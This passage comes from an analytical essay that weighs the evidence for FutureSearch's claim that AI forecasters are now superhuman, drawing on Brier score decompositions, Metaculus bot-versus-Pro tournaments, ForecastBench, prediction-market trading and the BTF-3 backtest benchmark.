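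In the earlier example of twenty events, the better forecaster gave half of them a 90% chance and the other half 10%, and the events happened at those rates, so the calibration error is 0. Refinement is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and the last term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is therefore 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09, as before.

FutureSearch gives the share of yes answers on BTF-2 as 27.3%, so the last term, which no forecaster can change, is 0.273 × 0.727 = 0.198. Someone who answered 27.3% to every question would have perfect calibration but no refinement, and would score 0.198.

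| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Average of four agents | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Because of technical failures, these scores cover only 1,367 of the questions, or 1,300 for Grok, so a few differ slightly from those above. The parts also don't add up exactly, because of rounding and because each group mixes slightly different forecasts.

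Grok was the best calibrated of the single agents but the least accurate. Its probabilities roughly matched how often events happened, but it was poor at telling which events would happen. It beat a constant forecast of 27.3% by only 0.033, about half of Opus's margin.

FutureSearch's system beat Opus by 0.011. For scale, being 10 percentage points away from the best possible forecast on every question worsens the score by 0.01. Refinement accounts for 0.006 of the lead (0.081 − 0.075) and calibration for 0.003 (0.005 − 0.002), so refinement probably contributed about twice as much. It contributed more even allowing for rounding, which could put the refinement gain as low as 0.005 and the calibration gain as high as 0.004.

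This doesn't refute the paper's view. Asking how a forecast might be wrong can improve refinement if it turns up a fact that changes the answer, such as the Christmas closure in Nigeria. But most of the system's advantage over Opus came from telling events apart, which a general habit of caution wouldn't have produced.

The plain average of four agents had the same refinement as the FutureSearch system to three decimal places, so nearly all of the system's lead over that average came from calibration. It isn't clear whether that lead reflects better reasoning. Liptay and colleagues list adjusting forecasts to match past calibration among the methods that improve accuracy, but in an earlier version of the paper they wrote that their system had no explicit calibration step.

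The case for awareness of uncertainty rests instead on the forecasters' written rationales. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each one and ranked ten good habits, taken from Tetlock's work, by how prominent they were. One is the pre-mortem, or asking in advance why a forecast might turn out wrong. It ranked in the top three in 37.8% of the FutureSearch system's rationales but only 9.5% of Opus's.

The comparison is weak evidence of better reasoning. FutureSearch's system writes its rationales to a fixed structure, which the researchers admit probably affected the rankings, and includes a discussion of key uncertainties. The other agents were told only to write a brief summary. Gemini ranked its own rationales along with the other agents', and it was given only the final text.

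All five authors work for FutureSearch, which sells forecasts from the system they rated best, though they declared no competing interests. They acknowledge that they may have overfitted the system to these questions, tuning it to quirks that won't recur. The questions also cover less than three months. Newer models may have fewer of these weaknesses, and on the later BTF-3 the best single agent is within 0.005 of FutureSearch's system.

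### Situations without precedent

Schwarz says one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to FutureSearch in a tournament on ordinary, near-term questions, but thinks he would have a huge edge in a world transformed by advanced AI. He argues that models learn from past events, and that forecasting in such strange times would require creative thinking.

Schwarz replies that AI is improving so quickly that it will master this kind of thinking too. He adds that people aren't very good at imagining such a world either, so AI has a lower standard to meet. He admits that this is hard to test and that a sudden transformation would be "the wild west".

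His point about the low bar is fair, but the rest of his reply is a prediction about future models. The evidence on current models gives some support to the human forecaster. One of the errors the expert reviewers found was relying on a base rate after circumstances had changed, which is a milder form of the weakness the forecaster describes.

BTF-2 provides little evidence about how well agents forecast more drastic changes. Bosse and colleagues, who created its questions, noticed that large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months. An agent can therefore do well on questions about such plans by expecting delay, but that habit would be dangerous in a crisis, when institutions may act within days.

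### The same mistake in many forecasts

Schwarz found another weakness in his own work through the 33 AI forecasts he used to predict Claude Fable's return. He didn't know why the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from the model, so he considered four explanations. By 23 June he put the probability of political leverage at 52%, worries about foreign access at 30%, an honest mistake at 10%, and a dangerous capability at 8%. He had AI agents forecast what would happen if each explanation were true, then combined the results.

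Nearly all the forecasts assumed that Americans would get Fable back before foreigners did. The combined forecast was that foreigners probably wouldn't regain access in 2026 at all. But Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Averaging the explanations couldn't remove an assumption they all shared, just as averaging a crowd's forecasts can't remove a shared bias. If the four explanations implied, say, a 5%, 10%, 10% and 15% chance that foreigners would get quick access, the combined forecast would fall between 5% and 15%, however Schwarz weighted them.

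Checking the forecasts against one another doesn't solve this either. Schwarz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find contradictions between them and then adjusted them by hand, but this can't catch a mistake that all the forecasts share. It could even make the forecasts less accurate if the one that disagrees is right. Before the outcome was known, he had warned in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* that using AI agents to find flaws in other agents' work might compound errors. He also showed the conditional forecasts to a superforecaster, who thought they looked very good.

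FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) calls foreign access the "clear miss" and counts three other main predictions as successes. The final median for the timing was 9 July. Counting that as a success is generous, since on 23 June Schwarz expected a wait of 16 days and it took eight. The report also counts the prediction that the dispute would end in a compromise, but Schwarz had already said that this category covered several quite different deals.

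In the July interview with Labenz, Schwarz said he still hadn't worked out exactly where his reasoning failed. He might have been unlucky, but he thinks the forecasts shared a faulty assumption. FutureSearch is nonetheless building linked forecasts into its product, so each new forecast can draw on earlier ones. Schwarz reports that an early method for making forecasts consistent improved accuracy on the company's own benchmark. The links could also spread a wrong assumption from one forecast to many others.

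## What evidence does he point to, and what does it show?

In the July 2026 interview, Schwarz pointed to Metaculus's tournaments, ForecastBench and FutureSearch's own trades on prediction markets. These measure AI against different human forecasts, from those of a team of Pros to market prices. FutureSearch's pastcasting benchmark, Bench to the Future, doesn't compare AI with humans.

### Bots against the Pros

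Metaculus's bot tournaments set the hardest human standard. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of them, which Metaculus had picked largely at random. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't earn a bot a place. It pooled each team's forecasts and compared the two pooled forecasts.

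The comparison uses a head-to-head score, which on a yes-or-no question is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70) = −15.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.30) = 28.8. An average of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
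|---|---:|---:|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. Wilson gives the summer average and a p-value of 0.935, which are enough to estimate the last interval.

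A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, while a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The spring interval is narrow enough to make a Pro lead of much more than five points unlikely, so the near-tie isn't just a result of too little data. The summer result is closer to zero but less precise. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives an average score of about −1, a slight Pro lead, with an interval of roughly −4 to 2.

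Schwarz couldn't have cited either result in the interview. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring comparison on 2 September, two months later. In July, the latest published comparison with the Pros was still the bots' worst result, −20. His claim was stronger than the best public evidence supported at the time, though newer evidence comes much closer to supporting it.

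The near-tie is between teams, however. In spring, the top individual bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot. By summer, only four Pros beat every bot, though Pros still took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots doesn't help indefinitely, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

FutureSearch contributed little to the spring result. Its bot answered only 51 questions and wasn't on the team. Its average score would have put it in the top five, but Metaculus warns that with so few questions, the score may have been luck. In summer the bot took part fully and finished a close second out of 284, according to FutureSearch, so it probably helped produce the newer near-tie.

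The spring tournament also gives some support to Schwarz's view that a well-built scaffold now matters. Metaculus runs simple bots that search the news and answer a prompt of about 30 lines. One of these won in early 2025 and another came second the next quarter, but the best finished only 18th in spring 2026. Competitors' newer models may explain part of the drop. The best simple bot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4.

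### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots forecast the same questions, about fifty a season. Schwarz said several AI systems were ahead of the community prediction in tournaments like this, but he gave no figures.

Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and a bot from Preseen came third. At that point, Metaculus's users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. In mid-November, laertes was still first with 1,098.5 points. FutureSearch had 1,021.5, which placed it between the second- and third-highest-scoring humans.

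That is a strong result for AI, but luck can matter a lot over fifty questions. Only two of the ten best humans from spring were in the top ten partway through summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

The finance results are mixed too. Preseen's bot beat all the humans in one round of Metaculus's Market Pulse contest, which helped persuade Alexander that bots might have an edge in finance. But in the third-quarter contest, the forecaster MarcosO beat FutureSearch by 1,457 points to 1,363.

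### ForecastBench

Schwarz said that various AI systems, including his own, had passed the superforecaster median on ForecastBench. Whether that is true depends on which leaderboard is used. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The preliminary leaderboard scores only the data questions, while the tournament leaderboard scores both kinds.

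Ten days after the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 AI entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The institute called several systems on the tournament leaderboard statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the superforecaster median was still at the top. It considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Schwarz's claim was therefore right about data questions but premature about the whole benchmark.

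By mid-November, FutureSearch listed model-4 as the tournament leader, with 69.5 points out of 100. It listed its own best bot as 19th of 506, with 67.6. If that ranking includes the superforecaster median, at least one AI has now passed the median overall.

The human forecasts in the comparison were made by 39 superforecasters, once, on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Today's AIs answer different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. In August the leading AI, built by the company Cassi, had an adjusted score of −0.0220.

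Cassi's lead of about 0.005 is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval is −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters.

Both the human and AI forecasters also see a recent market price with each market question, so they can score fairly well by repeating it. Dominus calculates that repeating the price would earn 70.9 points, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. ForecastBench's own simple models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it. After correcting for having tested 527 entries, Dominus found none that clearly beat the price it was shown. The score on market questions mainly measures how much a forecaster can add to an existing crowd forecast.

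In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes several objections to the claim of parity. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are essential to their usual method. This is a serious objection to any claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is instead unfair to AI, because it compares a single AI with the median of a whole crowd. Both objections are valid, since the benchmark sets a higher standard than one superforecaster working alone, but probably a lower one than a team whose members can talk to each other.

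If human skill changes slowly, as Schwarz argues, the age of the baseline matters less than Good Judgment suggests. The bigger problem is the statistical link between old and new questions, which the institute admits becomes less reliable over time. The link can also mislead readers, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3. By August it had fallen to 75.6, even though their forecasts hadn't changed.

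Another objection, from a superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment, is that with so many AI entries, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This is a good reason to distrust whichever entry is first, but it applies less to the general result, since several independent systems have reached similar scores.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but their greater confidence made little difference to their Brier score, since a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 instead of 0. There were also only a few such decisions to compare.

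### Trades and stocks

Once a week, FutureSearch looks for high-volume markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, mostly about geopolitics, and bets on some of them. Schwarz said in the interview that if you make even one profitable trade, "you're allegedly beating the entire market". One profitable trade is almost no evidence of that, because someone who bets at random at fair prices will also win sometimes.

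FutureSearch has made hundreds of trades, but that is still a small sample for judging its profits. Suppose a bot buys shares for 50 cents in events that have a 55% chance of happening. It earns an average of 5 cents a trade, but individual results vary from that by about 50 cents. It would take about 400 trades for the average profit to reach twice its standard error, and more if the bets were on related events. Schwarz says that FutureSearch's profits fluctuate wildly because the sample is small.

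Profits may also have little to do with forecasting. Schwarz says that most of the AIs making money on Polymarket do so by other means:

- market-making, or offering to both buy and sell and keeping the difference between the prices
- arbitrage, or exploiting inconsistent prices
- trading on news before others react

An AI can also check more markets than a person has time for. Alexander met a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and he suggests that speed and diligence partly explain such results.

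The stock portfolio has a different problem, which is its age. In August 2025, FutureSearch ranked stocks by forecasting companies' fundamentals, and Alexander reports the company's claim that a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the overall market was beating it by 25%. Schwarz says the portfolio looks extremely good but only shows how good one method was ten months earlier, and that was months before the improvement he considers decisive. The result isn't evidence about AI forecasting if it came from luck, and if it came from skill, then beating the market didn't require the superhuman level that he says arrived later.

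Better evidence on how agents compare with market prices comes from outside the company. Wang and colleagues blocked known prediction-market sites so that agents couldn't copy the price. On 54 Polymarket questions, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market, and the best three were slightly more accurate. The sample is too small to show that those three are better than the market, but it suggests that the leading agents can roughly match a market without seeing its price.

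### Bench to the Future

BTF-3, the latest version of FutureSearch's benchmark, has 2,386 questions and no human forecasts. FutureSearch's system has the best Brier score, 0.116, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 0.120 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 0.135. The difference between the first two is statistically significant because both answered the same questions, which removes much of the noise.

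FutureSearch's system combines several runs, including some by Opus 5, so it has an advantage over any single agent. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, omits FutureSearch's top row for this reason. On BTF-2, a plain average of four agents beat the best of them by 0.005, about the size of FutureSearch's lead over Opus 5 in this table. GPT-6 Astra also ran at a low reasoning setting and Opus 5 at a very high one, so the table doesn't compare the models on equal terms.

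BTF-3 is exactly the kind of backward-looking test that Schwarz and his colleagues warned about in 2024. Its frozen web pages keep out later news, but Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, while the questions date from late April and May. FutureSearch therefore made several checks:

- It asked Opus 5 about five surprising events from May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. The model got none right.
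- It looked at whether Opus 5's lead was larger on questions closest to its training period. The lead was no larger there, and was smaller on questions that resolved within days.
- It looked for suspicious certainty. Opus 5 made fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of the other models, and was never alone in being nearly certain and right.
- It read the sources behind Opus 5's biggest wins and found that all the important ones predated the questions.

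These checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 had memorised many outcomes. They can't rule out that it searched more effectively because it knew the spring's news better, a possibility FutureSearch acknowledges.

The search results may also contain hints about outcomes. Wang and colleagues point out that the search engine orders pages using today's Google results before removing those outside the frozen collection. An old page that became prominent because of later events could therefore appear near the top. Since every agent uses the same search engine, this might barely change their ranking while making all their scores too good. It would matter much more in a comparison with forecasts that humans had made live.

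Metaculus distrusts claims of parity with superforecasters that rest on such backtests, and wants the systems tested on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. FutureSearch partly agrees. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the company says that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses for development, and calls live tournaments its source of truth. Its live record suggests that its forecaster hasn't just learned the quirks of the company's own benchmark. The forecaster placed in the top 6% in all eleven of Metaculus's two-week MiniBench contests that had scores from June to October, and won three.

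The same article is more cautious than Schwarz was in the interview. It calls the record against humans "mixed" and says it is an open question whether any gap remains.

### Would this count as superhuman in 2024?

Alexander's July verdict of a near-tie fits this evidence, but his later rough chart, to which Schwarz added the scaffolded systems, is slightly less favourable to AI. It puts the crowd at 25, the best AI forecaster at 30 and professional superforecasters at 35. Alexander had earlier estimated 31 for AI and 36 for the professionals by extending the trend for ordinary models and adding nine months for a good scaffold. The nine-month figure came from Metaculus and was itself about nine months old. He called Schwarz's involvement in the chart an obvious conflict of interest, but said he trusted Schwarz and that the data were public. The direct contests with the Pros deserve more weight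 because the chart is an extrapolation.

Those contests also come closest to meeting the conditions Schwarz helped set in 2024, with live questions chosen largely at random from a good platform. The Pros are harder to beat than the crowd that the 2024 definition of "human-level" requires, so two near-ties with them are strong evidence that a team of the best bots is at least human-level in that sense. The case for a single agent such as FutureSearch's is weaker, because individual bots still trail the best Pros.

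"Superhuman" requires an AI to beat the crowd consistently, and none of his evidence shows this directly. FutureSearch chooses which markets to trade, so its bets aren't a random sample, and BTF-3 has no crowd to compare against. On ForecastBench the crowd is the market price, which no entry has clearly beaten. AI did very well in the Cup, but that was one season with about fifty questions. The near-ties with the Pros mean AI was probably ahead of the crowd, but how far ahead depends on how much the Pros beat the crowd by on those questions. If the rough chart is right, the best AI is already superhuman by the 2024 definition but still worse than the Pros.
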